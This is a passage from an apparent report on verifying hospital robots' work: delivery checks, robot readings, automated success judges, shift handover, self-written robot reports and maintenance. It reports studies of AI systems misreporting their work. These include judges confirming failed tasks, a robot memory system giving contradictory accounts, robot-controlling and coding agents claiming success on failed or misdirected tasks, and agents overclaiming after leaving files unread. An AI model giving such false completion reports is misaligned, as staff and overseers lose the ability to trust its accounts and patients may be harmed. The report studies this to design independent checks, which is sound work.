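| Ward scans the bags on arrival | A missing bag, or one for another ward | A bag that then sits on the counter |
| Nurse scans wristband and bag | The right bag at the wrong bed | The wrong contents under the right label |
| Medication record | A dose that nobody has signed for | A drip that came loose after the nurse signed |

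Suppose a pharmacy worker puts the bag for bed 12 in the next ward's compartment. The robot drives to both wards, staff on each ward unlock their own compartment, and the log shows two completed deliveries. The scan on arrival is the first check that can catch the mistake. Without it, the nurse for bed 12 may not discover the mistake until the dose is due and the bag is missing.

A bag with the right label but the wrong drug inside is harder to catch, because every later scan reads the label and shows a match. Only a check during preparation can prevent this mistake, such as having a second person look at the empty vials or scanning each vial before its contents go into the bag.

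Hospitals also differ in when pharmacists first check medication orders. According to *Closed-Loop Medication Management with an Electronic Health Record System*, American pharmacists verify orders in advance, except in some urgent cases. At Helsinki University Hospital, pharmacists verify only certain orders, such as those for high-risk medicines, and they do so afterwards. A robot in Helsinki could therefore deliver a wrong dose exactly as ordered before any pharmacist has looked at the order.

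One way to confirm at the bedside that a task was done is to send a nurse with the robot. *Assistive robotic systems in nursing care*, a review, describes a robot named WDBOT that collects the medicines a ward has ordered and then goes round the patients with a nurse, who checks each medicine and confirms on a tablet that the patient has been given it. This confirmation is much better evidence than an arrival time, but the nurse has to be there for the whole round, so the robot saves the nurse less work.

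The results from Qingdao look good but are hard to interpret, because the paper contains two different sets of error rates. In the abstract, delivery errors fall from 0.033% to 0.0073%, but in the results table the rates are ten times as high, falling from 0.33% to 0.073%. At 3,500 bags a day, the lower final rate would mean about one error every four days, and the higher one two or three errors a day.

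Even with the right figure, we couldn't tell which check had helped, because the hospital changed its labelling, packing software and deliveries at about the same time, while the number of wards doubled. Xu and colleagues compared three months before the changes with three months after, but they don't explain in their methods section how staff discovered the errors. If a ward never checks what it received against what it should have received, some errors won't be counted.

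If the data link between the hospital's record system and the machines is lost, the hospital's plan is for staff to verify and register the bags by hand and for the information department to synchronise the records later. Until then, a nurse's screen may show a delivery as unfinished even though she already has the bag.

### When the robot measures a patient

When a robot takes a patient's temperature or blood pressure, its sensor produces a number and a time. Software adds the patient's identity, either from a wristband scan or from the bed the patient is supposed to be in, and sends the reading to the electronic record. A "completed" measurement may mean that the robot took a reading, that the reading reached the record, that it is under the right patient's name, or that it is correct.

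The record system can hold the robot's blood pressure reading as provisional until a nurse accepts it, or file it at once for her to review later, depending on how the hospital has set it up. A hospital should find out which arrangement comes with the robot before using it on patients.

Holding a reading until the nurse accepts it gives her a chance to notice that a blood pressure makes no sense for the patient she saw ten minutes ago, and to take it again. It also takes up her time, and if she accepts forty readings at once she probably isn't examining any of them, since people tend to trust a machine that is usually right. Filing the reading immediately gets it to the doctor sooner, but he may act on it before anyone notices that the cuff had slipped. A reasonable compromise would be to require acceptance for any reading that could change a treatment, and to mark the rest clearly as unreviewed.

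A nurse who accepts the robot's readings from the desk can spot an unusual number, but not a plausible one that belongs to the patient in the next bed. The robot therefore has to identify the patient at the bedside, which is a problem when wristbands are missing or unreadable.

The reading may also get lost between the robot and the patient's record. Georgadarellis and colleagues describe a new defibrillator whose cable fitted the emergency department's other devices but didn't work with them. A hospital that buys a measuring robot should compare some of the readings on the robot's display, and their times, with those in the record, because a delayed reading can look like a new one.

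### Can a second model judge the robot's work?

Engineers used to program a robot arm's movements step by step, but many newer robots run on models that learn tasks from examples. Such a robot may drop something and carry on with its task. Automatic success detection is meant to catch these failures by using a sensor or a second model to check whether an action worked. The robot can then stop, try again or call for help.

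The simplest check is a sensor in the gripper. *ORB* (Qiu, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a mobile manipulator that fetches and restocks operating-room supplies with a suction gripper. The robot uses feedback from the gripper to detect whether it is holding something, and it abandons the movement if the grip fails or the object slips. In a mock supply room, it completed 80% of its retrievals and 96% of its restocking tasks. The suction signal doesn't depend on the cameras and is good evidence that the robot is holding a box, but it can't show whether it is the right box.

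To judge more than the grip, researchers use vision-language models, which process both images and text. They give the model the instruction and a recording of the attempt, and it classifies the attempt as a success or a failure. *Guardian* (2025) presents one such model, trained on failures created by altering recordings of successful attempts. Robots succeeded more often with the model added to their control system, both in simulation and in the real world. Such a model can therefore help determine when to retry, even if it is often wrong.

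These judges are much less convincing as proof that a task was done. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 of them, including Guardian, on 2,197 attempts from 14 public collections. The robots had failed in 1,176 of these. The researchers scored each judge by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes and the share of failures it recognised, so guessing scores 0.5. The best judge, Google's general-purpose model Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.77. Guardian scored 0.63 overall but did considerably better on two collections that its makers had built.

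The judges did well when an object's movement showed whether the attempt had worked, but badly when success depended on contact, such as whether a part had gone fully into its socket. On a collection of assembly tasks of this kind, no judge scored above 0.60. Many hospital tasks also depend on contact, such as connecting a tube or closing a clamp.

Some judges missed failures and others raised false alarms. Gemini 3 Flash recognised only 40% of 30 staged kitchen failures. RoboFAC-7B recognised all 30 failures in a different set but also marked 28 of the 30 successes as failures. Its makers had reported an accuracy of about 81%, but about 80% of their test attempts were failures, so a judge that answered "failed" every time would have scored nearly as well.

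Navasardyan and colleagues also read some of the reasoning that Gemma-4-31B-it, one of the better judges, wrote before its answers. When the evidence was unclear, the model tended to conclude that the task had succeeded. In one recording, the robot dropped an apple on the way to a bowl, leaving the bowl empty, but the judge wrote that the apple was clearly visible inside it. This is the worst kind of error for a hospital, because the judge would be confirming the robot's own false report that the task was completed.

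Newer models may do better. Simply cropping the picture to the area that matters raised the best judge's score by 2.3 percentage points. A majority vote of the three best judges helped less, scoring 0.78 compared with 0.76 for the best judge alone.

*RAFAIL* (Schneider, Welte and Rayyes, 2026) describes a different approach, a detector that monitors the robot while it works. It learns from successful demonstrations how pairs of objects, such as a cup and a bowl, should be positioned at each stage of a task. It raises an alarm when an important pair departs too far from those demonstrations. The team tested it on a real arm that had to put a cylinder in a bowl, set a fallen cup upright and pour a ball from a cup into a bowl. They varied the positions of the objects and added clutter, and the arm failed in 135 of 178 attempts.

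The detector caught 79 of the 135 failures (58.5%) and raised a false alarm in 5 of the 43 successful attempts (11.6%). It did worst on putting the cylinder in the bowl, where it missed two-thirds of the failures. That task is probably the closest of the three to restocking a shelf. When the team removed the filter that ignores less important pairs of objects, the detector caught 86% of failures but raised false alarms in 70% of the successful attempts.

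False alarms would be a bigger nuisance with a robot that usually succeeds. If ORB tried to restock 1,000 items and failed on 4% of them, a detector with RAFAIL's error rates would catch about 23 of the 40 failures and raise about 111 false alarms. More than four in five alarms would therefore send someone to look at a correctly stocked shelf. This is only an illustration, since nobody has tried RAFAIL on ORB.

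None of these judges has been tested in a working hospital. FailBench consists of recordings and simulations of robot arms at tabletops, with no mobile robots, and Schneider and colleagues used a laboratory bench. A hospital would have to run its own trial with its own supplies and lighting, and have a person check a sample of both the alarms and the reported successes.

A check is also weaker when it relies on the same information as the robot. RAFAIL doesn't examine the inner workings of the robot's learned model, but it uses the same camera and relies on that model's estimates of how far the task has got and which objects matter. If the arm blocks the camera's view of the cup, neither the robot nor RAFAIL has an image of it. If the robot's model wrongly estimates that the pouring is nearly over, RAFAIL compares the scene with the wrong stage of the task. Agreement between the two is then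 weak evidence that the task was done, because the same fault can cause both to be wrong.

Extra cameras help only if the judge uses them. In one FailBench recording, some grapes appeared to be in the gripper from one angle, but two other views showed them still on the table. The judge had all three views and still rated the attempt a success. A weight sensor in the destination bin, or a technician's scan of its contents, would be better evidence because a bad camera angle wouldn't affect either.

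## How does the robot's work enter the shift handover?

When a nurse's shift ends, a robot may still be carrying something she sent. She knows what is in its drawer, which patient needs it and by when. The obvious time to pass this on is shift handover, when staff going off duty transfer information and responsibility to the staff coming on. There seem to be no published studies of wards that include their robots in handover, and no published hospital procedures for doing so. A hospital that wants a procedure has to develop it from research on handover between people and from the way staff already check other machines.

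The closest example of a robot's work entering the handover is a table on the website of China Medical University Hospital in Taichung, Taiwan. *Smart Hospitals and Care Robots* lists handover among the jobs the hospital's robots support, with the robot there to "receive shift information, generate nursing records". The hospital gives no procedure or results. A robot with that job would take notes on the nurses' handover, but those notes wouldn't show whether its own deliveries had arrived.

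### Does a robot that never goes home need a handover?

*Nurses' Handover Satisfaction* defines handover as the process that transfers responsibility for patients, along with critical information, from one nurse to another. *Improving the Accuracy of the Gynaecology Handover Process* cites earlier research which found that handover also transfers authority, and that both sides take an active part in working out what is going on. The article in 聯合新聞網 that described Nurabot as needing no handover was right about the machine, since it keeps its memory between shifts, but a robot can't take over a nurse's responsibility for patients. If it is still carrying a patient's antibiotic when the shift changes at seven, the incoming nurse has to learn that she should now expect it.

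Even a reliable robot will fairly often leave staff with something to explain at handover. NVIDIA, the chip company whose technology Nurabot uses, reports 98% accuracy in navigation tasks, though it is unclear whether that figure comes from a ward or a simulation. If it meant that one trip in 50 failed, a shift with 24 trips would have a 38% chance of at least one failure.

The Taiwanese article also suggests using Nurabot at night, when fewer nurses are on duty. *Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic* describes the handover to the night doctor as particularly critical, because she has more patients, doesn't know most of them and has less supervision from senior colleagues. A night nurse is probably in a similar position, and she didn't order the errands the robot is still running.

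### SBAR and I-PASS

Hospitals use fixed formats for handover so that staff don't leave things out. SBAR stands for situation, background, assessment and recommendation. A nurse could use it for a late medicine:

- **Situation:** the six o'clock antibiotic for bed 4 hasn't come.
- **Background:** the pharmacy loaded it at 17:20, and the robot has been standing by a lift since 17:35.
- **Assessment:** the patient can wait until seven.
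- **Recommendation:** if it isn't here by 18:45, ask the pharmacy for another dose.

A task log could supply most of the situation and background, but the assessment has to come from someone who knows the patient.

*Improving Patient Handoffs and Transitions in Care Among Residents* lists the five elements of I-PASS, which are illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency planning, and synthesis. The action list covers what still needs doing, and the fourth element covers what might go wrong and what to do then. In the synthesis, the person coming on duty repeats the main points back. A robot's unfinished missions would fit in the action list. A screen that lists the missions can't replace the synthesis, because it can display them without anyone reading them.

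The main evaluation of I-PASS, by Starmer and colleagues, covered nine training programmes for hospital doctors in the United States and Canada. According to *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff*, medical errors fell by 23% after the change and preventable adverse events, meaning avoidable harm to patients, fell by 30%. *Adapting the I-PASS Handoff Program for Emergency Department Inter-Shift Handoffs* puts the starting rates at 24 errors and four preventable adverse events per 100 admissions. The improvement would then be five or six fewer errors per 100 admissions, and about one fewer case of avoidable harm. (That paper gives the fall in errors as 26%, but *I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital* also has 23%.)

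This is good evidence for structured handover, with some limits. The programmes introduced training and an electronic tool along with the mnemonic, so the mnemonic's separate effect is unknown, and a before-and-after comparison can also pick up the effects of other changes. The evaluation studied handover between doctors in training on children's wards and didn't involve robots.

A better handover doesn't always lead to measurably better results for patients. Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues analysed 705 electronic handovers for *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (2022). Eighteen months after the I-PASS intervention, eight of nine handover elements were markedly better than before, but outcomes such as readmissions and urinary infections showed no significant difference.

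There is less evidence on nurses. *Effect of mind mapping combined with the SBAR shift turnover model* compared two groups of seven nurses on a heart ward. Those using SBAR with a mind map took an average of 1.9 minutes per handover, compared with three for the others. One nurse in the SBAR group and five in the other left something out of the handover or its record, but with groups this small the difference could be due to chance.

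Two or three minutes of handover leaves little time to report what a robot has done. In *Observations of nursing staff compliance to a checklist for person‐centred handovers*, Sharp, Dahlén and Bergenmar (2019) observed 43 handovers on two Swedish wards that had a 13-item checklist, and none covered every item. If a hospital added six lines about robots for every patient, nurses would probably skip them, or skip something more important to make time.

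It also matters where the handover takes place. Under UTMC's *Handoff Communication* (2025), a nursing guideline from the University of Toledo's hospital in Ohio, nurses hand over at each patient's bedside at the change of shift. This works for reporting a late antibiotic for bed 4, but not a broken robot that isn't tied to any one patient. Some wards begin with a "global handover", in which the nurse in charge gives an overview of all the patients, as *The influence of nursing handover on nurses' mental health* describes. The nurse could report an out-of-service robot then, and the bedside handover would need to mention a robot only if that patient is waiting for something.

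### What the next shift needs to know

The table lists what the staff coming on duty need to know about the robots. The owner given for each item is a suggestion, since no published procedure assigns one.

| Item | What to pass on | Who could own it |
|---|---|---|
| Unfinished mission | What the robot is carrying, for whom, and when the patient needs it | The patient's next nurse; for general supplies, the nurse in charge |
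| Failed mission | Whether anyone has sent a replacement | The department that sent the item |
| Item still in a drawer | Which robot and drawer, and who can open it | The sending department, until a named person takes the item out |
| Reading not yet accepted | The value, the time and any doubt about it | The patient's next nurse |
| Robot out of service | Which jobs now need a person | The robot team, or technical staff where there is no team |
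| Workaround in force | What staff are doing instead, and until when | The nurse in charge |

An item left in a drawer is the easiest to lose, because each side can assume that the other has it. At the University of Maryland Medical Center, early software for the TUG robots called for nurses to take responsibility for medicines when the medicines arrived at the unit, according to Drug Topics' *Robotic medication delivery enhances patient care*. Under a rule like that, a nurse who is about to leave becomes responsible for a medicine that arrives at 18:55. It would be safer for the pharmacy to remain responsible until somebody takes the medicine out, since other pharmacy staff are still there when one pharmacist leaves. If the pharmacy closes at night, the hospital has to name someone else.

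Staff also need to know whom to call. LifeBridge (2008), an American hospital group, told employees to phone the pharmacy if they saw a TUG robot having problems, and it printed the extension. This simple instruction works equally well for a nurse who has just come on duty.

Workarounds cause a different problem when staff don't know about them or continue them after they are no longer needed. Suppose the robot's link to the lifts fails on Friday and porters start carrying all the blood samples. Someone who comes back on Tuesday may put a sample in the robot because they don't know about the change. Or the link may be working again by Monday while the porters go on carrying samples for weeks. Every workaround therefore needs an end date, or at least a date when someone will check whether it is still necessary.

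### A worked example: 24 missions in one shift

In this invented example, a ward's robot has 24 missions between 7 a.m. and 7 p.m. At 6:30 p.m. the nurse in charge compares the task log with the receipts, which are the scans that laboratory, pharmacy and ward staff made when they took items out.

| Missions | Task log | Independent record | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | Complete | A receipt for each | Nobody |
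| 1 | Loaded, not yet delivered | None | The next nurse for bed 4, who needs the antibiotic by eight |
| 1 | Returned to the supply room | The supply room has scanned the dressings back in | The nurse in charge, who decides whether to order them again |
| 1 | Complete | None | The nurse in charge, who phones the laboratory |

The task log alone would show only two problems, the antibiotic and the dressings. It has 22 complete missions, but there are only 21 receipts. She finds the odd one out like this:

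1. She matches each completed mission to its receipt by number. Comparing the totals isn't enough, because if someone had scanned another item twice, there would be 22 receipts and the totals would agree.
2. Mission 17 has no match. It was a tube of blood from the patient in bed 9. The log shows that the robot reached the laboratory at 16:10 and that someone opened the drawer at 16:12.
3. She phones the laboratory, where a technician looks on the bench and in the tray of unscanned tubes. If the tube is there, he scans it and decides whether the blood is still fit to test.
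4. If it isn't there, the robot team searches the robot and finds out whose badge opened the drawer. Meanwhile the nurse for bed 9 asks the doctor whether to take another sample.
5. If nobody has found the tube by seven, the nurse in charge gives the problem to her successor by name, with the laboratory's extension, and the successor repeats it back.

Software should do the matching and give her only the three exceptions. It also needs a cut-off time. A delivery that reached the laboratory at 18:28 may have no receipt at 18:30 because the technician is busy, and if every such case raised an alert, nurses would soon learn to ignore them. The ward could leave out missions from the last half hour and pass them to the next shift's check. This kind of comparison will not find items that were never logged, such as a tube that someone dropped into an open drawer without requesting a mission.

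Hospitals already use end-of-shift reports for other machines. A draft policy from the University of Toledo, for example, tells staff to run a report of their own activity at the electronic medicine cabinet after every shift, sign it and send it to the pharmacy, where nursing audits the reports for compliance. This produces a regular signed record, but the signature shows only that someone printed the report, not that anyone checked it against a second source.

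Innovapptive's *Submit Your Shift Handover*, a guide to software for inspection rounds, also requires operators to confirm that every round is done, saved or skipped with a reason before they submit the handover. The same rule for robots would make it harder to overlook an open mission.

### Can the robot write its own report?

A robot that described its own shift in plain English would save someone from reading the log. DeChant and Bauer (2022), in *Summarizing a virtual robot's past actions in natural language*, proposed this as a research task and tested several ways of doing it. DeChant, Akinola and Bauer (2023), in *Learning to Summarize and Answer Questions about a Virtual Robot's Past Actions*, then trained a single model to write summaries and answer questions from video frames from a simulated household robot. 85% of its longer summaries matched the correct account exactly in settings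 it had seen in training, but only 47.5% did in new settings, although about 94.5% of the words there were right.

The gap between those last two figures is dangerous in a handover. If the robot reports "Picked up the antibiotic, went to ward 5 and put it in the drawer", a single wrong word could mean that the medicine is actually on ward 6. The model tended to make such mistakes. It misidentified objects, especially small ones, and its descriptions of locations sometimes differed from the correct account, though they were not always wrong.

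Newer systems can cover a much longer period. *Episodic Memory Verbalization using Hierarchical Representations of Life-Long Robot Experience* (Bärmann, DeChant and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that arranges the robot's history as a tree. The lowest level holds camera images, the robot's position and its current action. Software turns each moment into a list of objects and their positions, groups the moments into events, and groups the events by the goal the robot was pursuing. A large language model then summarises those groups, and summarises the summaries, until a single summary covers the whole history. To answer a question, the language model starts at the top and opens only the branches that look relevant, going down to the original images if necessary.

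If the software misrecognises an object, the higher summaries in such a tree may repeat the error, as Bärmann, Plewnia and colleagues (2026) note in *Learning to Forget*. Their version also deletes old details to save space. In a test on recordings of a real humanoid robot in a laboratory kitchen, it answered 16% of the questions correctly and 36% at least partly correctly. The test was deliberately hard, because half of the questions concerned details that the system had probably deleted. But the best variant, which deleted nothing and built its tree only when someone asked a question, still answered only 38% correctly and 53% at least partly correctly.

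Bärmann and colleagues also ran their system live on the robot for several weeks. In one conversation, a user asked whether the robot had reached the fridge, and it answered that it hadn't. When the user asked why not, it answered that it had never tried. The user then asked both questions at once, and it answered that it had stopped on the way for a reason it had no record of. A nurse who heard only that the robot had never tried would have no reason to doubt it.

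*Learning to Live* (2026), from the robot maker AgiBot, reports much better results. The team recorded 24 hours of video from a robot in an office building, built a searchable memory from it and asked six questions about the day, three times each. The system scored 29.5 points out of 30. One question was who owned two cups on a meeting-room table. The system identified the person who had brought the green cup to the meeting, but it didn't name an owner for the black cup, which had been there before anyone arrived. A general-purpose AI agent with access to the same memory once named someone at the meeting as the black cup's owner. If a handover listed the owner as unknown, somebody would try to find out, but they probably wouldn't if it gave a wrong name. Six questions about a single day are too few to estimate how often the system would make such a mistake, and the team was testing its own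 product.

A summary can be more useful than a bare log entry. *I Can Tell What I am Doing* (2024) describes a robot that failed to put a cup in a sink, then succeeded on the next try after a person guided it. The robot's written summary includes the failure and the help, which the next shift would want to know about. *What did the Robot do in my Absence?* (2024) describes software that condenses 40-minute videos from search-and-rescue robots for an operator who has been busy elsewhere. A hospital's robot team could use something similar.

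The most important item in a robot's report is whether it finished the job, and AI agents often get that wrong. *CodeActionBench* (2026) tested three agents that control robots by writing code, with 75 attempts each. The agent using OpenAI's Astra model failed 20 times and claimed success in three of those cases. The two using Anthropic's Opus claimed success in 13 of 38 failures and 11 of 41. Agents also make the opposite mistake. In *Done, But Not Sure* (2026), one model achieved its goal in 399 simulated episodes but didn't report it in 201 of them. This mistake is less dangerous in a hospital, but it would send the next shift looking for a box the robot has already put on the shelf.

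Software agents have the same problem. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes one that passed 225 tests and reported that it was done, but had uploaded its work to the wrong place, much as a robot might deliver to the wrong ward. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file unread in 67.9% of runs. Between 59% and 96% of those runs, depending on the model, ended in a misleading report. The two studies are only indirect evidence about robots, but a hospital robot's summary would probably come from a similar language model.

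*Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) advises researchers to check independently whether their agents have completed a task, and to report how often the agents falsely claim they have. A hospital could ask a supplier for that figure before buying. The hospital could also have the software fill in the receipts from the laboratory's and pharmacy's records, so that the language model describes only what happened on the way.

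### Every mission, only the exceptions, or a sample as well?

At the end of a shift, staff could review every mission, only those with a known problem, or those plus a random sample of the rest. Nobody seems to have compared the three options for hospital robots. Relay Robotics advertises more than 800 deliveries a month per hospital, 99.8% of them successful. If those figures are right, a hospital would have one or two failed deliveries a month.

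Reviewing only the one or two failures would take very little time. But if the list of failures comes from the robot's own log, the review can't find a delivery that the log wrongly shows as complete. Suppose the log is wrong in this way about four of the 800 deliveries. Checking all 800 against independent evidence should find them, but a person who reads hundreds of correct records in a row is likely to stop looking closely.

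Randomly checking one delivery in ten would mean 80 checks a month, with about a 34% chance of catching at least one of the four bad deliveries in a given month and about a 92% chance over six months. Sampling is therefore a reasonable way to discover that the hospital has a problem, but it does little to protect a patient whose medicine is misdelivered today. Even if all 80 checks in a month found no errors, the true error rate could still be nearly 4%, or about 29 bad deliveries a month.

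It is probably best to have software compare every mission with its receipt and have people look into the mismatches. For the random sample, someone should also check the item itself, because a receipt can be wrong. Staff should check items such as narcotics, or blood that would be hard to draw again, every time. The software should also choose the sample, because staff who pick missions when they have a spare moment will mostly pick them from quiet afternoons and seldom from the night shift.

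## Who inspects, cleans and maintains the robot?

When a robot breaks down, the nurse in charge can tell the next shift that it is out of service, but she usually doesn't decide when it can work again. Somebody first has to find the fault, repair it and test the repair. Robots that still run need attention too, because brakes wear, batteries lose capacity, and a drawer with a broken lock can look like one that works.

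The maker's manual is the first place to check, because makers often restrict who may do which jobs. Clearpath Robotics does so in its manual for the Husky A300, a rugged wheeled robot that isn't meant for hospitals. Only Clearpath's authorised staff may do maintenance that the manuals don't describe. Repairs need a qualified person and identical replacement parts, and only the manufacturer or an authorised service provider may work on a damaged battery. Anyone moving the robot by hand must first put it into emergency stop or shut it down. In a hospital, a rule like that last one would apply to a nurse pushing a stuck robot away from a fire door, so nurses need to know it even if they never repair anything.

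Clearpath Robotics' *Ridgeback User Manual*, which covers an indoor base for robot arms, requires the organisation that deploys the robot to understand the hazards, put safeguards in place and train everyone who may come into contact with it. A hospital can train its nurses, porters and cleaners but not every visitor, so for visitors it has to rely on safeguards such as a lower speed or a quieter route.

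### What to check, and how often

The table is a proposed division of the work. A hospital would have to take the exact tests and intervals from its robot's manual.

| When | What to do | Who does it | What to record | Who returns the robot to service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the day's first mission | Check battery, brakes, emergency stop, sensors and drawer locks | Robot team, or trained technical staff | Robot number, name, time, each result | The same person, if every check passes |
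| Between missions | Wipe drawers and handles; disinfect after a leak or an isolation room | Whoever unloads it; cleaning staff for disinfection | Time, product and reason for any disinfection | The person who disinfected it |
| At the maker's service interval | Measure wear and battery capacity, test the sensors | Supplier or an authorised technician | Measurements, new parts, software version | Hospital technical staff, after a test drive |
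| After a fault or collision | Look for damage, find the cause, repeat the daily check | Robot team; supplier for restricted repairs | What happened, cause, repair | A named manager who didn't do the repair |
| After a software update | Test routes, lifts, doors, drawers and alarms | Robot team | Old and new versions, test results | The same named manager |

The daily check has to fit around the robot's work. If Moxi 2.0 runs for the 18 hours a day that Diligent advertises, it has six hours left and spends much of that time charging. Staff can look at the drawers and wipe the sensors while it charges. To test the brakes and the emergency stop, they have to drive it along an empty corridor, press the button, and check that it stops and stays stopped. When the supplier's helper isn't there, somebody else has to do this.

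### Cleaning between missions

A robot that visits every ward can carry dirt and germs between them, and several people touch its screen and drawer handles on each trip. *Considerations on Standardization in Smart Hospitals* (Ahn, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot from a Korean pandemic project that delivers food and medicines to patients and also collects rubbish or healthcare waste. If it did both on one round, someone would have to disinfect it before it carried the next meal. A hospital can avoid much of this cleaning by using a separate robot for waste, or at least a compartment kept for waste.

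The laboratory technician who unloads a specimen drawer will probably be the first to see that a tube has leaked. The technician therefore needs a way to take the robot out of service immediately. Otherwise the robot may leave to collect medicines while the technician is still trying to report the leak.

For isolation rooms, the simplest rule is that the robot stops outside and a nurse carries the item in. This keeps its wheels out of the room, though its handles still need wiping if the nurse touches them after coming out. If the robot has to go in, cleaning staff should disinfect it before it goes anywhere else. The control system could enforce this by blocking the next mission until someone has recorded the cleaning. That would stop a hurried nurse from sending the robot off early, but it wouldn't show how well it had been cleaned.

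Hospital disinfectants can also damage a robot. In the Husky manual, Clearpath warns that some cleaning agents, including ammonia and household detergents that contain it, harm plastic parts. The list also includes gasoline and carbon tetrachloride, so it was apparently not written with hospital wards in mind. Before signing a contract, a hospital should compare the disinfectants its infection control team has chosen with the products the robot's maker approves as safe for parts such as sensor windows. If no product is on both lists, the hospital has no approved way to disinfect the robot.

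Technicians also need protection. In the 2021 edition of *Managing Medical Devices*, the MHRA, Britain's medicines and devices regulator, advises staff to decontaminate a device before anyone inspects or repairs it, and to declare in writing that they have done so. The guidance concerns medical devices, but the precaution makes as much sense for a transport robot with a leaking blood tube in its drawer.

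### Who may put the robot back to work?

After an emergency stop, a robot may need a quick look or a full inspection, depending on why it stopped. SoftBank Robotics' *Stopping the Machine in an Emergency* gives the steps for a floor-cleaning robot. Pressing the button stops the robot and sends an alert to a pager, but the power stays on. Before releasing the button, the user must check that the machine and the area around it are safe. The user then turns the button, checks that it has sprung up, and presses start to resume cleaning.

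This procedure is sensible if a visitor pressed the button because the robot came too close, but it isn't enough after a collision. A knock can move a sensor without leaving a mark, so the person who restarts the robot might see nothing wrong. If a forward-facing sensor has turned by two degrees, the robot will misjudge the position of an obstacle five metres away by about 17 centimetres.

Suppose a robot runs into an occupied bed at two in the morning. A hospital could handle it like this:

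1. The nurse presses the emergency stop and checks the patient.
2. She marks the robot as out of service and phones the technician on call. If there is something urgent in a drawer, the technician arranges for someone with access to take it out.
3. The technician tells the supplier's remote operators not to restart the robot.
4. Before anyone changes the software or replaces a part, the technician saves the task log and photographs the damage.
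5. The robot team or the supplier looks for the cause, repairs the robot and repeats the daily check.
6. A named manager reads the record, watches a test drive and returns the robot to service.

The third step is easy to forget. Remote operators routinely restart stopped robots, and an operator who can't see the dented bed might mistake the collision for an ordinary blockage. The hospital and the supplier should agree in advance that nobody restarts a robot remotely after a collision until someone has examined it.

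The last step may leave the robot idle until morning, with porters doing its work, which is a real burden on a short-staffed night. But a technician who has spent two hours on a repair will want to believe it worked, and a second person is more likely to ask for another test.

### Updates and security patches

A software update doesn't change how the robot looks, but it may change how the robot approaches a lift or how long it waits before calling for help. Hospitals have good reason to install updates, because those from Diligent Robotics (2026) draw on the experience of the whole Moxi fleet, but each update needs a test.

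A short test will catch only the worst problems. If an update causes one trip in 20 to fail, ten test runs have only a 40% chance of including a failure. For a 95% chance, the hospital would need 59 runs, or about two and a half days of work for a robot that makes 24 trips a day. It is therefore safer to update one robot first, have it carry routine supplies for several days, and update the rest if it does well. A hospital with a single robot can't do this, so it should ask the supplier how the update has performed elsewhere and whether the update can be reversed.

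Security patches can't always wait that long. In 2022 the security company Cynerio disclosed several flaws in the software that controls TUG robots, and Aethon released updates to fix them. Once such flaws are public, an unpatched robot is easier to attack, and an attacker who gets control of it may be able to move it or interrupt its deliveries.

Mobile Industrial Robots' *MiR100 Hook User Guide* (2020), for a robot that tows carts, covers passwords and security patches as well as the battery, brakes and emergency stop. This is useful because the person who maintains the robot will come across the security instructions. But the supplier writes the patches, the IT department knows the hospital's network, and the robot may belong to a logistics department with no experience of patching, so each could reasonably assume that another has dealt with a patch. One named person should receive the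 supplier's security notices, make sure somebody installs each patch, and then check the version number on every robot, including spares.

### Medical device or transport equipment?

Whether a robot is a medical device depends mainly on what its maker intends it to do. A robot that carries linen is transport equipment, while a robot that measures blood pressure includes at least one medical device. This classification usually decides which department looks after the robot.

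Medical devices generally go to clinical engineering, the department that maintains equipment such as infusion pumps and ventilators. It keeps an inventory of each device's number, location, service dates and faults, and would treat a robot in that inventory the same way. Transport equipment tends to go to facilities or logistics. Those departments know about trolleys and lifts but may not have anyone who can test a laser sensor.

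American hospitals have to maintain a robot even if it isn't a medical device. A federal regulation, 42 CFR 482.41, requires hospitals that take part in Medicare, the public insurance programme, to maintain their equipment to an acceptable level of safety and quality. In guidance from 2013, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services applied this to building equipment such as lifts and generators as well as to medical equipment. Hospitals have to test equipment before its first use and again after major repairs or upgrades, so they would have to decide which software updates to a robot count as major upgrades. They may depart from the manufacturer's maintenance schedule if qualified staff have assessed the risk, unless the equipment is new and has too little maintenance history. A hospital with a new model of robot would probably have to follow the manufacturer's schedule at first.

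In the United Kingdom, the guidance depends more on whether the robot is classed as a medical device. In *Managing Medical Devices*, the MHRA recommends that a director or board member take overall responsibility for a hospital's medical devices, and that the hospital keep records of each device, including its maintenance. A delivery robot falls outside that guidance, although workplace safety law still requires employers to maintain their equipment. The hospital could manage the robot under the same system, which would give the robot a maintenance record and make a senior person responsible for it.

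Maintenance is harder to divide when a robot does both kinds of work. Suppose a hospital adds a blood pressure cuff to a transport robot. Clinical engineering checks the cuff's accuracy every year, and logistics services the wheels. If the robot then runs into a door frame, logistics may repair the base and send it back to the wards without anyone checking whether the collision damaged the cuff's pump. The inventory should therefore list the robot as one item with several parts, and both departments should sign off before it returns to service.

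### What the two standards require

A safe machine can still be dangerous in use. *A Standard for Safety Management of Personal Care Robots* (Nakabo, 2019) makes this point in explaining why Japan wrote a standard for the organisations that use robots as well as for those that make them. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) now has two standards, ISO 13482 on the maker's duties and ISO 31101 on the operator's. Both are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them.

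ISO 13482 dates from February 2014 (AIST, 2019). Makers have used it for hospital robots. Panasonic (2016), for example, obtained certification for HOSPI, which carries medicines and specimens. The second edition, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, covers both commercial and personal service robots but excludes medical applications, so a maker can't rely on it alone for a robot with a medical purpose.

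The 2024 draft of the second edition has requirements for batteries, braking, use of lifts, a maintenance mode, cyber security, and interlocks that prevent an unintended start or restart. It also covers the user manual and the service manual, which the hospital's own checks depend on. Cleaning and disinfection have their own heading only in the chapter on wearable robots, so a hospital shouldn't assume that a certificate covers how to disinfect a delivery robot's drawers.

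The edition a certificate refers to is also worth checking. In June 2026, ISO still listed the second edition of ISO 13482 as a final draft that would replace the 2014 edition. *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*, a page by the testing company Intertek, already refers to a 2026 edition, so the new edition may have been published since.

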